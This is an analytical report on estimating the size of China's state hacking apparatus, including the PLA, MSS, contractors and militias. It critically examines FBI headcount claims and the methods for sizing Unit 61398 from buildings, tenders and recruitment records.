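# Estimating the Scale and Resourcing of China's State Cyber Apparatus

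## Who would be counted as a Chinese state hacker

China's state cyber apparatus consists of the people and organisations that carry out, or directly support, hacking for the Chinese state. Some of these people serve in the armed forces, some work for ministries, and others work for private companies under contract. They steal commercial and government secrets, follow dissidents abroad and gain footholds in foreign infrastructure that the armed forces could use in a war. The Chinese government does not publish how many there are, so foreign officials and researchers have to estimate. Their estimates differ widely, partly because the evidence is limited and partly because they count different people.

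### The organisations

The military part belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). From the end of 2015, the PLA kept its space, cyber and electronic warfare units in the Strategic Support Force. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and formed three arms from it, including the Cyberspace Force. *The Cyberspace Force* (Costello, 2025) reconstructs the new arm's layout from recruitment notices, procurement documents and academic research. Five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, each roughly matching one of the PLA's theatre commands, collect and analyse technical intelligence. A sixth body of the same rank, the Cyberspace Operations Base, handles offence for the whole country. The reorganisations since 2015 also split, merged and renumbered units, which makes them harder to count.

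Many people in the Cyberspace Force never access a foreign network, so counting the whole force as "the PLA's hackers" includes people who do other work. The Operations Base alone has psychological warfare units and electronic warfare troops who track and jam satellites from sites with 30-metre antennas. Its research wing includes what is probably a subsidiary of the Wuxi institute that developed China's Sunway supercomputer chips.

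The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence service. It conducts most of China's cyber-espionage worldwide and has taken over most of the PLA's share of that work, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities*, a 2022 report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The ministry works largely through provincial departments and municipal bureaus, which seem to target different countries. China Brief's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* pairs the Shanghai bureau with the United States and its main allies, Zhejiang with northern Europe, and Qingdao with Japan and the Koreas.

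The MSS's 13th Bureau runs the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which reviews software for government use. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kozy (2022), drawing on his years at the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the reviewers learn early about serious software flaws and the ministry can pick the best ones for its own intrusions. The Commission thinks it likely that the MSS's own hackers work in the centre's branches, which makes its employees hard to classify, since any of them might be inspecting software, spying or doing both.

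The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, also works through provincial and municipal bureaus, and it buys hacking services to watch people it regards as threats, including Uyghurs who have left China. Some bureaus want to do their own hacking. In a contract that leaked in 2024, the Chengdu office of i-Soon, a hacking company, offered to train a police bureau in Xinjiang in network attack and to provide the premises and equipment for the bureau to run its own operations. The police force is very large, and the number of officers who have since become part-time hackers is unknown.

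Contractors are private companies that sell intrusions, stolen data, tools or training to state agencies. Some are more closely tied to the state than others, and for a headcount this matters more than the details of their business. i-Soon was a commercial firm looking for customers, while Hainan Xiandun was a front that the MSS's Hainan department set up with help from a local university. Hainan Xiandun's staff were contractors on paper, but an analyst could reasonably count them as MSS personnel.

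Individual hackers also move between these categories. Kozy describes how Tan Dailin went from a university dormitory in Sichuan to working for the PLA, which housed and paid his group in 2006 while they probably broke into American defence networks. Police arrested him in 2009. By 2011 he seems to have been working for a contractor, and Kozy believes he later hacked for the MSS while running his own businesses. Anyone counting hackers by organisation would have had to reclassify him as he moved, and for part of that time decide whether he was a state hacker or an ordinary criminal.

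China's cyber militias are a legal part of its armed forces, made up of civilians who keep their jobs. *Cyber Militias Redux* (Green, 2025) explains that a local military office asks a company, university or government department to supply a unit, so people generally do not join on their own. The unit answers through that office to the PLA's regional command. The security companies Qihoo 360 and Antiy both host such units, and some detachments pose for group photographs in uniform in front of the company logo. *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Green, 2025), a longer study, examined 136 units, but nobody outside China knows the full number. The Commission allowed for thousands or even tens of thousands, a range too wide to be a useful estimate.

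Universities and research institutes supply all of these bodies with people and research. The Commission cites a tally of at least 23 Chinese universities that conduct research related to cybersecurity, and one of them, Xidian, reportedly runs a joint graduate programme with the Guangdong branch of the MSS's evaluation centre. A few universities have been more directly involved. For example, a professor at Hainan University who worked with the MSS allegedly offered students and staff up to $73,000 for software flaws. But Dakota Cary, a researcher on Chinese cyber policy who testified to the Commission, judged that most universities probably take no direct part in hacking campaigns. It therefore makes sense to treat universities as a source of recruits and leave their students out of the total, though a student who has sold the MSS a usable software flaw has arguably contributed more than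 many of its employees.

### The jobs inside a hacking unit

An intrusion requires several kinds of specialist. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software, ideally zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about. Tool developers turn these flaws into working exploits and write the malicious code that runs on the victim's machines. Infrastructure staff register internet addresses and maintain the servers through which the attackers send commands and receive data. Operators break into the network, move from machine to machine and copy the data they want. Linguists translate the stolen data, analysts interpret it, and managers choose the targets and assign the work.

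Published definitions differ on who counts as a state hacker. The Commission borrows a scheme from researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which divides offensive capability into five functions: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, building malware, running the technical command systems, managing operations, and training and support. The scheme leaves out linguists and the analysts who read the stolen documents. That makes sense for assessing what it takes to get into a network, but it would undercount the staff of an espionage organisation, which needs these people to make use of the stolen files.

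Job titles alone do not show who is a state hacker. China Brief lists posts from a leaked roster of staff at i-Soon's Chengdu office whom the company had cleared for secret work. The roster includes software development engineers, an operations and maintenance engineer, a human resources manager, a multimedia designer and several people responsible for confidentiality. None of the listed titles refers to hacking.

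A single intrusion can also involve people from two employers. Kozy describes a case in which MSS officers paid contractors to break into a European target and spread through its systems. The contractors then handed direct access to the officers, who used it themselves. Counting only MSS staff or only contractors would miss some of the people involved.

### One unit, three honest answers

Suppose a Chinese agency has a hacking unit of 1,000 people. The unit is invented, and its staffing proportions are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not to estimate those of any real unit.

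| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Operators | 50 |
| Tool developers | 100 |
| Vulnerability researchers | 50 |
| Infrastructure staff | 100 |
| Analysts | 250 |
| Linguists | 200 |
| Managers, trainers, security and administrative staff | 250 |
| **Total** | **1,000** |

An official who has seen the payroll, or a researcher who has measured the building, will report 1,000 hackers. A security engineer who counts only the people whose technical work makes an intrusion possible will add up the first four rows and report 300. Someone who counts only the people who break into networks will report 50. The highest figure is twenty times the lowest because each covers a different group of people, and none of them is an exaggeration.

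The confusion gets worse when a writer compares two countries and counts a different category of people in each. The Commission reported that the PLA had as many as 60,000 cyber personnel who "could support cyberwarfare missions", ten times the number of operators in the Cyber Mission Force, the operational teams of U.S. Cyber Command. The Chinese figure includes everyone who could lend support, while the American figure is described more narrowly. In the same passage, the Commission cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute, as saying that 18.2 percent of the units in China's Strategic Support Force concentrated on offence. Multiplying the two figures gives about 10,900, but this is not a count of offensive hackers, because the percentage is a share of units, which may differ greatly in size, and an offensive unit also includes translators and clerks.

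### Four quantities behind one word

Most disputes about the number of Chinese hackers involve at least two of four quantities. The total number employed, 1,000 in the example, bears on budgets, office space and recruitment. Buildings and payrolls give a better estimate of it than of the other three. The number of operators, 50 in the example, indicates more about how many networks the unit can work inside at once, although improved tools let each operator handle more.

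Surge capacity is the people the state could add to its standing force in a crisis. Militias are the obvious source, and Green argues that an estimate of wartime strength that omits them is too low. Thorne (2024), in *Devin Thorne Testimony*, also expects the authorities to call on private companies in a conflict, potentially for technical staff to work in cyberspace. If the invented unit could draw on 400 militia members from a nearby telecoms company, its wartime strength would be 1,400. The number of operators might barely change, since much militia work consists of defending networks and keeping communications running, but the militia would free regular staff for attacks by taking over routine duties.

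It is uncertain how quickly militias could do more than that. Green believes that select units could move from support to front-line operations with little delay because their members already have the skills. His evidence comes largely from Chinese military writing and mobilisation documents, whose writers have an incentive to describe the system as working. In 2022 the Commission found that neither the PLA's reserves nor the militias had been effectively integrated into exercises at the operational level. Green, writing three years later, reports regular joint training, so the system may well have improved, though not necessarily by adding people. Recorded Future (2022), a threat-intelligence company, concluded that the wider militia reform aimed to streamline the force and raise its skills without expanding it.

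Wartime surge figures can also count the same people twice. In wartime the PLA may call up staff from the MSS and the police, which would enlarge the military's force but not the national total. A Qihoo 360 engineer who belongs to the company's militia unit and also works on a state contract could be counted as both militia and contractor. A surge adds to the national total only when it brings in people who don't already do state cyber work in peacetime.

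Output is what the force can achieve, and it can be unrelated to headcount. In early 2021 a group that Microsoft called HAFNIUM broke into customers' systems through previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Experts estimated that there were 30,000 or more victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide, all within days. Those figures are almost useless for estimating how many operators took part, because a flaw in widely used software lets a small team reach a huge number of machines. According to Kozy, several other groups with suspected links to both the MSS and the PLA also quickly began using the same exploit.

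Output can also rise without more staff. Before the PLA's reforms, its departments, services and regions each had their own people to find flaws, build tools and obtain servers. Costello argues that pooling this work under the Operations Base lets units share what they make and lowers the cost of each operation. If he is right, a force that cut duplicate developers could have become more dangerous even as it shrank.

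### Why there is no official figure

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. Most governments hide their hacking capabilities because a target that knows the methods can block them. China also routinely denies that it hacks other countries, and a published headcount would undermine those denials. It has been open only about its military. A 2015 defence white paper acknowledged for the first time that China was building a force capable of offensive cyber operations, and Chen (2022), in *John Chen Testimony*, noted that the Strategic Support Force alone among Chinese cyber actors had an openly acknowledged mandate to use such operations to win a war. Even so, an assessment published by the U.S. National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2019) called Xi Jinping's few remarks on the force's role "almost comically circumspect". Units go by numbers instead of names, and the Operations Base has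 appeared under several titles, including the bland Information Technology Force. Costello worked through thousands of documents and still had difficulty finding specific numbers.

The other reason is administrative, though this is only an inference from the evidence. Much of the hiring happens far from Beijing. Drew Thompson, a former U.S. defence official who studied the i-Soon files, found that all of the company's clients were at the provincial level or lower. Local military offices can raise or disband a militia unit with little notice, and its members change as people change jobs. Beijing presumably knows how many soldiers and ministry officers it employs. A total that also covered the contractors' staff and the militias would require figures from hundreds of local offices using the same definition of a hacker, and there is no public evidence that anyone has asked for them.

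## Officials' headcount claims, from 180,000 cyberspies to fifty to one

China publishes no figure for its hackers, so writers who want one often quote American officials. Two of the best-known claims came from the FBI. In 2010 a journalist described a classified FBI report that put the total at 180,000. In 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that Chinese hackers outnumbered the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. The FBI did not publicly explain how it arrived at either claim. Wray's is easier to examine because one side of the ratio is the FBI's own staff, and the FBI has to justify its budget in public.

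### A classified report, described by one analyst

The 180,000 figure comes from Gerald Posner's article *China's Secret Cyberterrorism* (The Daily Beast, 2010), published a day after Google disclosed an attack from China and said it might leave the country. Posner's source was a senior FBI analyst who asked for anonymity because he wasn't authorized to discuss the report. By this account, the FBI believed that since 2003 the Chinese army had built a network of over 30,000 military cyberspies and more than 150,000 private-sector computer experts. Posner added the two and called the total an army of 180,000 cyberspies. The Chinese embassy replied that China forbids all cyber crime and that the accusations came from a "Cold War mentality".

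Private-sector experts make up five-sixths of that total, and the article does not explain who they were. They could have been employees of hacking contractors, members of militia units or engineers the army thought it could call on. Posner wrote that their mission was to steal American secrets, which suggests they were already at work. If many were instead available only in an emergency, the 180,000 combines a standing force with reserves, and the standing force may have been much closer to 30,000.

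The article also attributes the whole network to the army and never mentions the MSS. The PLA did a larger share of China's cyber-espionage then than it does now, but a count that left out the civilian intelligence service would still be incomplete. If the FBI counted MSS hackers among the "private-sector" experts, it mislabeled them.

One detail in the article gives reason to doubt that the information was passed on accurately. Posner places China's "Information Warfare Militia Units" under the Ministry of Public Security and says they monitor domestic internet traffic, but Green's research on the cyber militias shows that they answer to the military. The FBI report, the analyst or Posner may have confused two organisations, and the headcount reached readers through the same sources.

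The article supports its claim of a huge force with a count of attacks on U.S. Defense Department computers, which rose from 44,000 in 2007 to 55,000 in 2008 and more than 90,000 in 2009. It does not define an attack. Elsewhere it describes a Chinese program that scanned defence and industrial networks thousands of times a minute. Such a program would exceed 90,000 probes within an hour, so the annual totals must count something rarer. Taken at face value, the headcount and the 2009 total imply one attack on the Pentagon per year for every two cyberspies. The cyberspies presumably had other targets, but that many attacks would hardly require 180,000 people.

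### Wray's ratio and the budget hearing

Wray made his claim on 27 April 2023 before the House subcommittee that handles the FBI's funding. He said that even if all of the FBI's "cyber agents and intel analysts" worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber "FBI cyber personnel by at least 50 to 1", according to Rev's *FBI Director Wray Appears Before House Committee to Discuss Agency Budget Transcript* (2023). Warminsky, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, quotes nearly identical words from Wray's prepared remarks.

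Wray was there to request funding. Less than two minutes after giving the ratio, he raised the FBI's request for 192 more cyber positions and about $63 million. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the House had narrowly voted the day before to cut the bureau's funding by 22 percent. An agency head in that position has an incentive to choose the most striking comparison available. The comparison can still be true, but the incentive helps explain why he compared China's hackers with the FBI's small cyber staff rather than with the much larger number of Americans who work on cyber operations and defence.

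He did not say how many Chinese hackers there are, where the FBI's estimate came from or whom it covered. In the previous section's hypothetical unit, counting the whole payroll instead of only the operators changes the answer twentyfold. "Chinese hackers" could also include criminals who do no work for the state, and Wray told the subcommittee that it was getting harder to distinguish state hacking from cybercrime.

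Wray may have given a ratio instead of a number because the FBI keeps the size of its cyber programme secret. If he had also said that China had 50,000 hackers, anyone could have divided that figure by 50 to work out the size of the FBI's cyber staff. This is only an inference, and the estimate of Chinese hackers may well be secret too.

### What the budget documents reveal about the FBI's side

Converting the ratio back to a number of hackers requires the FBI's cyber headcount. In its budget request for fiscal year 2024, the FBI (2023) asked for 37,312 positions: 13,662 special agents, 3,215 intelligence analysts and 20,435 professional staff. These positions cover all the bureau's work, from terrorism cases to firearm background checks.

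The U.S. Department of Justice's *Keep Our Country Safe* (2022), a fact sheet on the 2023 budget request, lists how many cyber positions the FBI wanted to add but marks the existing number as classified. The department's *Keeping Our Country Safe* (2024) does the same. It does give the existing staff of a small programme in the department's National Security Division that handles legal work on foreign cyber threats. That programme had 11 positions, 10 of them for attorneys.

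For fiscal year 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed 155 existing positions for FBI cybersecurity. The people in these positions protect the FBI's own computers and do not investigate Chinese hackers, so 155 is not the missing number. Multiplying it by 50 would give 7,750 Chinese hackers, which is far too low because it starts from the wrong group.

A better clue comes from Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's cyber division. He told Congress in 2022 that the FBI had "more than 800 cyber-trained agents" in its field offices and their satellites, according to a 2023 opinion article in The Cipher Brief that argued against cutting the bureau's budget. At 50 to 1, 800 agents imply 40,000 hackers. The figure for Wray's comparison should be higher, because he also counted analysts. But agents with cyber training might spend much of the year on other cases, so the 800 may include some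 people whom Wray would have left out.

The answer depends on whom he meant to include:

| FBI staff in the comparison | Approximate number | Chinese hackers implied at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-trained agents only | 800 | 40,000 |
| Cyber agents and cyber analysts, lower assumption | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Cyber agents and cyber analysts, higher assumption | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Cyber agents, cyber analysts and cyber professional staff | 2,200 | 110,000 |
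| Cyber-trained agents and every FBI intelligence analyst | 4,000 | 200,000 |

Only the first row uses a figure that an FBI official gave for cyber staff. The second and third use round numbers chosen for illustration, but these can be checked against the size of the bureau. If the FBI has about 800 cyber agents, a total of 1,000 requires 200 cyber analysts, which seems modest. A total of 2,000 requires 1,200, more than a third of all the analysts in the FBI's request, which is hard to believe because the bureau also needs analysts for terrorism, foreign spies and organised crime. So on the narrow reading of Wray's words, the implied number of hackers is probably nearer 50,000 than 100,000.

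His sentence allows wider readings. It begins with agents and analysts but ends with "cyber personnel", which could also cover professional staff. Across the whole bureau, agents and analysts hold about 45 percent of the positions. If the same were true of the cyber programme, 1,000 agents and analysts would belong to a workforce of about 2,200, and the ratio would imply 110,000 hackers. The last row of the table takes "cyber" to describe only the agents, and so includes every analyst at the FBI. That reading is grammatically possible but unlikely, because the sentence ends with "cyber personnel".

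Wray also said "at least", so every figure in the last column is a minimum. The ratio looks rounded too, and the testimony doesn't show how much the FBI rounded it.

A ratio of this kind can also change because the FBI's staffing changes, so a higher ratio from a later director might reflect a smaller FBI rather than more hackers in China. If the FBI had 1,000 cyber agents and analysts facing 50,000 hackers, the ratio would be 50 to 1. According to Warminsky, the 192 positions that Wray wanted were for 31 agents, 8 analysts and 153 professional staff. Granting the whole request would therefore have added only 39 people to the group he was counting and lowered the ratio to about 48 to 1. A 22 percent cut spread evenly over the original staff would have raised it to about 64 to 1.

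### Whether the ratio fits the other figures

The 2010 report and the 2023 ratio both came from the FBI, and they are difficult to reconcile. If China still had 180,000 hackers in 2023, a ratio of 50 to 1 would require 3,600 FBI cyber agents and analysts. With about 800 agents, the other 2,800 would have to be analysts, nearly nine in ten of the bureau's total. With a more believable staff of 1,000, the ratio would have been 180 to 1. "At least 50 to 1" would be correct in that case, but a director asking for money is unlikely to have understated the threat by more than two-thirds.

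By 2023, the FBI had probably stopped using the 180,000 figure or was counting a different group. The implied total of about 50,000 lies between the earlier report's 30,000 military cyberspies and its total of 180,000. That is roughly what one might expect if the FBI had kept the soldiers, added the MSS and its contractors, and dropped most of the loosely described private-sector experts. No public document confirms this, and the difference could equally reflect a new method or a garbled 2010 account of the report.

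The Commission's 2022 figure of up to 60,000 PLA cyber personnel is also hard to reconcile with the 50,000 in the second row of the table, because it is larger even though it leaves out the MSS, the police and the contractors. The two figures are compatible only if the Commission counted people whom Wray would not have called hackers, or if the true ratio was well above 50. The first explanation is likely, since the 60,000 covers everyone who could support cyber warfare.

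### How the comparison changed in retelling

Some people who repeated Wray's claim changed the American half of it. Potomac Officers Club's *FBI Seeks Budget Increase in Fiscal 2024 to Address Cyber Capability Gaps* said Chinese hackers outnumbered "U.S. hackers" 50 to one, which replaces the FBI's investigators with America's offensive force. The Commission's comparison implies about 6,000 operators in the Cyber Mission Force, so a 50-to-one ratio would mean 300,000 Chinese hackers. Even if the PLA had 60,000, another 240,000 would have to work elsewhere in the apparatus.

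Infosecurity Magazine changed the wording in the same direction, but less. Its report on a speech Wray gave in September 2023 quotes him as saying that Chinese hackers outnumber "the US cyber personnel", which could include people in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and, on a loose reading, private security staff. Semafor quoted the ratio correctly but then wrote that the extra money would help pay for 200 more cyber agents, when the request included 31.

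FBI agents and Chinese hackers also do different jobs, so even an accurately quoted ratio does not show how many of the intrusions the FBI can handle. The agents investigate intrusions, help victims and build criminal cases. A single intruder can create work for many investigators, but an investigator who identifies a server that intruders use can disrupt many intrusions.

### "Bigger than every other major nation combined"

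Wray paired the ratio with the claim that China has a bigger hacking programme than every other major nation combined. He made that claim twice at the April hearing, once in his opening statement and again when a member asked what a 22 percent cut would do to the FBI's work. People often quote the two claims together, though neither follows from the other. Chinese hackers could outnumber the FBI's cyber staff 50 to 1 and still be fewer than all the people who hack for other governments.

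Wray could have meant "bigger" in staff, money, number of intrusions or amount of data stolen. The only support in his opening statement was that China had stolen more American personal and corporate data than all other nations combined. That is a measure of output, which the HAFNIUM intrusions showed is a poor guide to headcount, so his claim could be true even if China did not have the most hackers. If he did mean staff, China might have more total employees than all the others combined but fewer operators.

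"Every other major nation" is also unclear, mainly because it may or may not include the United States. In the same statement, Wray named Russia, Iran and North Korea as the other countries that threaten American networks. His claim is fairly modest if he was comparing China only with those rivals, but very strong if he was including the United States and its allies, and he gave the subcommittee no evidence to check the stronger claim. His statement about stolen data doesn't clarify which he meant, because the United States does not steal its own citizens' data and so would not be part of that comparison.

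The claim was also broader in at least one account. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrased Wray's September speech using the original form of the claim, then quoted him as saying that Chinese cyber power was bigger than "the rest of the world combined". That would add every smaller country with a hacking unit and make clear that the comparison includes the United States.

### Use of the claims since 2023

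Wray repeated both claims in his September 2023 speech at a conference run by Mandiant, a Google-owned security company. Sandra Joyce, Mandiant's head of global intelligence, told Infosecurity Magazine that the figures were not so surprising, given how sophisticated some Chinese groups had become. But sophisticated groups need not be large, so her comment does little to confirm a headcount.

Wray kept using the 50-to-1 ratio into 2024, but by then the FBI was requesting far fewer new cyber staff. It had sought 137 additional cyber positions for fiscal year 2023 and 192 for 2024. The FBI's *FY 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) asked for 12, four of them for agents, and left the details to a classified addendum. The smaller request does not necessarily mean that the bureau had become less worried about China. The Justice Department expected the FBI to lose funding for 900 positions under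 a temporary spending measure, and restoring some of those took priority.

There is less evidence about whether FBI leaders still make either claim. In September 2026 Brett Leatherman, who by then led the FBI's cyber division under a new director, Kash Patel, launched a cyber strategy at a conference in Washington. According to The National, he said that no threat posed a greater risk to national security than China. The newspaper's report of the launch contains neither the ratio nor the comparison with other major nations, but a single news report cannot show that the FBI has dropped them. Anyone who quotes 50 to 1 today is relying on an estimate from 2023, and the size of the FBI's cyber staff may have changed since then by an amount that is not public.

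## Sizing units from buildings, tenders and job advertisements

Outsiders cannot check how the FBI arrived at its totals. Researchers who work from public records can show every step, so readers can see where an estimate might go wrong. Even a secret military unit needs offices, buys equipment, recruits graduates and employs engineers who publish papers, and analysts can try to estimate its size from the records these activities leave. The best-known attempt is *APT1* (2013), by the security company Mandiant. The report concluded that APT1, a group to which Mandiant had traced years of intrusions, was PLA Unit 61398 in Shanghai. It estimated the unit's staff at hundreds, perhaps thousands.

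### Matching a unit number to a place

The PLA gives its units five-digit cover numbers, which it displays outside barracks and on uniforms and stationery. The numbers don't show what a unit does, so an analyst first has to find out which organisation the unit belongs to. Mandiant found no Chinese government website that linked Unit 61398 to the Second Bureau of the General Staff Department's Third Department, which then handled the PLA's signals intelligence. It found the connection in forum posts, CVs and an internal memo from the state-owned operator China Telecom. The memo gave the bureau's name in brackets after the unit number.

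Errors can enter even at this stage, because numbers and units do not match one to one. Costello explains that the Strategic Support Force had a block of only 100 new numbers and used them sparingly, mostly for units it had split, promoted or created. The Third Department's former Sixth Bureau, in Wuhan, appears in his research under both its old number, 61726, and a new one, 32059, so anyone who treated every number as a separate unit could count the same people twice. Addresses cause a similar problem. The headquarters of the Cyberspace Force's eastern base shares its site in Nanjing with an air force reconnaissance bureau, so an analyst cannot assign all the floor space there to either.

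### How many people fit in 130,663 square feet

Mandiant based its estimate of Unit 61398's size mainly on one building, at 208 Datong Road in Shanghai's Pudong New Area. Satellite photographs show that it was built between about 2006 and about 2008, and public records put its completion in early 2007. The building has 12 storeys and 130,663 square feet of space, and Mandiant judged that it held offices for about 2,000 people.

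Mandiant did not publish the allowance per person behind that judgement, but dividing the floor area by the headcount gives about 65 square feet, a square roughly eight feet on each side. That space has to cover a desk and a share of the corridors, stairs, lifts and toilets. A military unit may well work in such crowded conditions, but the estimate falls quickly with more generous allowances, and falls again if servers, meeting rooms and storage take up part of the building. The allowances below are illustrative, as is the assumption in the last column that offices fill two-thirds of the space.

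| Square feet per person | People, if offices fill the building | People, if offices fill two-thirds of it |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 870 |
| 150 | 870 | 580 |
| 200 | 650 | 440 |
| 300 | 440 | 290 |

Estimates for the same building range from about 300 to 2,000 people, and Mandiant's figure of 2,000 would mean a crowded building. Mandiant's published range of "hundreds, and perhaps thousands" is easier to defend, since most of the estimates in the table are in the hundreds.

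An estimate based on this building could also be too low. Mandiant noted that the unit had several buildings, some larger than this one. Three buildings of this size would hold about 2,600 people at 150 square feet per person, so the number of buildings matters as much as the space per person. Shift work would raise the total, because two or three people could use the same desk.

Estimating the number of hackers from all the unit's property would create a different error. Chinese phone directories listed the unit at five other addresses on Datong Road, one of them its logistics department. The unit also had a clinic, a kindergarten and guesthouses. Mandiant reasonably took these amenities as evidence of a large or high-ranking unit, but including their floor space in the estimate would count nurses and kindergarten teachers as hackers.

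Satellite images can show that a building exists and roughly when it was built, but the analyst has to assume that the unit is its only occupant and fills it. Street-level photographs of the Datong Road building show soldiers at the main gate and what may be generator exhausts at the back. If those are exhausts, the building may hold a lot of computing equipment, which would leave less room for people.

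Mandiant also estimated APT1's size from the intruders' computers, putting its infrastructure at more than 1,000 servers and inferring at least dozens of operators, potentially hundreds. These operators would have had support from linguists, malware authors, technicians, finance staff and people who passed the stolen files to whoever had requested them. The operator estimate covers a much smaller group than the estimate from the building, and the two together are not enough to determine what share of the unit broke into networks. Fifty operators in a staff of 2,000 would be 2.5 percent, while 300 in a staff of 870 would be about a third.

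Combining the two estimates also requires APT1 and Unit 61398 to be the same organisation, because the servers belonged to APT1 and the building to Unit 61398. Mandiant thought the evidence for this was strong but acknowledged one unlikely alternative, that a second secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

### Tenders and other purchases

Procurement records are more useful for finding units than for measuring them. Costello used a 2018 tender to locate the eastern base at an address in Nanjing, and other tenders to identify new sites belonging to Unit 32090, the electronic warfare arm of the Cyberspace Operations Base. He dates construction at four of these sites to 2021 or later. These sites track and jam satellites, so their construction does not show that China was adding hackers.

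Estimating staff from a purchase means assuming that the unit buys a fixed amount per person. China Telecom's memo shows how badly this can fail. In it, the company's staff discussed giving Unit 61398 six connections into two sets of cable ducts, at up to 40,000 yuan per connection, or at most 240,000 yuan in total. The purchase shows that the unit wanted its own fibre-optic lines and that a state company was willing to accommodate it, but not how many people worked there, because the lines could have served 50 people or 5,000.

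Software purchases have the same weakness. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission noted that units of the Strategic Support Force had bought foreign antivirus products, probably to test their own malware or look for flaws in the products. A large team might need only a few copies for that, while a unit protecting its office computers would need about one licence per machine. Buyers have no reason to disclose which purpose they had in mind.

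Units can also buy things without publishing a tender, which makes a force look smaller than it is. A single tender can cover several units, and an analyst who assigns the whole order to one of them will overestimate that unit's size.

### Job advertisements and academic papers

Mandiant found that Unit 61398 had recruited at the Harbin Institute of Technology and in Zhejiang University's computer science school. One position in circuits and systems required examinations in politics, English, mathematics and circuits, followed by an interview and a short written test. The unit often required English, which matched its targets, since 87 percent of APT1's known victims were headquartered in English-speaking countries.

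Job advertisements are good evidence of the skills a unit wants, but estimating its total staff from them also requires knowing how long people stay. If the unit's size is steady, its staff equals the number it hires each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. A unit that hires 100 graduates a year has about 500 of them if they stay for five years, and about 1,000 if they stay for ten. Analysts rarely know how long people stay, so the same advertisements can support either figure.

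The formula also overstates the size of a growing unit, because this year's intake is larger than the earlier ones that make up most of the staff. It understates a unit that fills many posts with officers from elsewhere in the PLA, who are not recruited through university advertisements. Duplicate notices can inflate the estimate. For the southern base, Costello cites pages from a technical university in Chengdu and from Peking University's careers centre, dated 12 days apart in March 2024. If both advertised the same vacancies, adding them together would double the estimated intake.

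Front companies make job advertisements harder to use. A notice from a numbered military unit identifies the employer as the PLA, but a notice from a front company does not reveal its link to the state. The MSS's Hainan department set up Hainan Xiandun, for example, and an analyst has to discover that connection before counting the company's vacancies as state recruitment. Tallies therefore leave out front companies that no one has identified.

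Academic papers name individuals, which the other records seldom do. Mandiant listed four authors who gave Unit 61398 as their affiliation. One of them, Li Bingbing, co-wrote a 2010 paper on hiding messages inside Microsoft Word documents. The others worked on operating systems, digital signal processing and network security. A fifth person, Wang Weizhong, said in a chamber of commerce biography that he had trained as an English linguist at the unit.

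Five names show only that the unit had at least five members over several years. Researchers publish more than operators or clerks do, and people in the most secret jobs may not publish at all, so the authors are unlikely to be a fair sample of the staff. The papers show some of the subjects the unit's members understood, but an estimate of how the staff divided between jobs based on them would probably overstate the share in research.

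All of these records can also disappear. Mandiant thought Chinese censors had probably altered or removed some pages mentioning Unit 61398, and it expected the unit to change its methods once its report was out. A unit that leaves fewer traces after exposure may have become more careful rather than smaller.

### The Third Department's 130,000

Mandiant reported that the Third Department, which included Unit 61398, had 130,000 personnel across 12 bureaus, three research institutes and 16 regional and functional bureaus. Mandiant took the number from a 2012 report that the defence company Northrop Grumman prepared for the U.S.-China Commission.

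The 130,000 figure would include soldiers at radio listening posts and language instructors as well as hackers, because the department intercepted foreign communications, trained people in foreign languages and looked after defence information systems. Mandiant compared the department's mission to a blend of the U.S. National Security Agency, the Defense Language Institute and parts of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks.

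The total of 130,000 can be compared with Mandiant's own work on Unit 61398. If each of the 12 bureaus had 2,000 people, they would account for 24,000, and the other 19 bodies would need about 5,600 each to make up the rest. The total could be correct, since interception sites can require many staff and Unit 61398 had other buildings, or it could be too high. Mandiant's estimate is too loose to determine which.

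The total also can't be used as an estimate of today's Cyberspace Force. The regional bases that Costello describes combine former Third Department bureaus with units from outside the department, drawn from the navy, the air force and the old military regions. The Operations Base has also absorbed electronic warfare troops from a different department. Nobody has published how many of the 130,000 moved into the new organisations, retired or went elsewhere in the PLA.

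### Where the figure of 60,000 came from

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took its 2022 figure of up to 60,000 PLA personnel who could support cyber warfare from testimony it received that February. In that testimony, *U.S. Military Strategy and Domestic Policy Coordination*, Schneider (2022) wrote that estimates of the PLA's cyber workforce "can be as large as 50,000-60,000". Schneider, then a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, stated that she had relied only on public, unclassified documents.

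Her footnote for the figure cites a March 2021 National Defense Magazine article on China's cyber capabilities and an incident in Mumbai. Neither she nor the Commission explains who first made the estimate, how they made it or which jobs it covered. Since neither document contains an independent count, the number has gained its authority through repetition, including under a congressional commission's name.

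The wording also became firmer as others repeated the number. Schneider gave a range and described it as the upper end of what people had estimated. The Commission kept only the top of the range, though it retained the words "reportedly" and "as many as". The Washington Times (2022) then reported that the PLA "employs as many as 60,000 troops" to support cyber warfare missions. The estimate had covered people, including civilians, who could support such missions, but the newspaper described them all as soldiers employed to do so. It did note that the number of MSS cyber staff was unknown.

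By choosing the top of the range, the Commission made the comparison with the United States more dramatic. Schneider had compared the Chinese range with the roughly 6,000 people in the U.S. Cyber Mission Force. The PLA's workforce would be about eight times as large at 50,000 and ten times as large, the Commission's figure, at 60,000. The 6,000 covered only part of the American side, and Schneider had cautioned that the U.S. Defense Department's whole cybersecurity workforce was difficult to estimate. She also called personnel numbers a "crude" way to gauge capability, useful mainly because better evidence is often classified.

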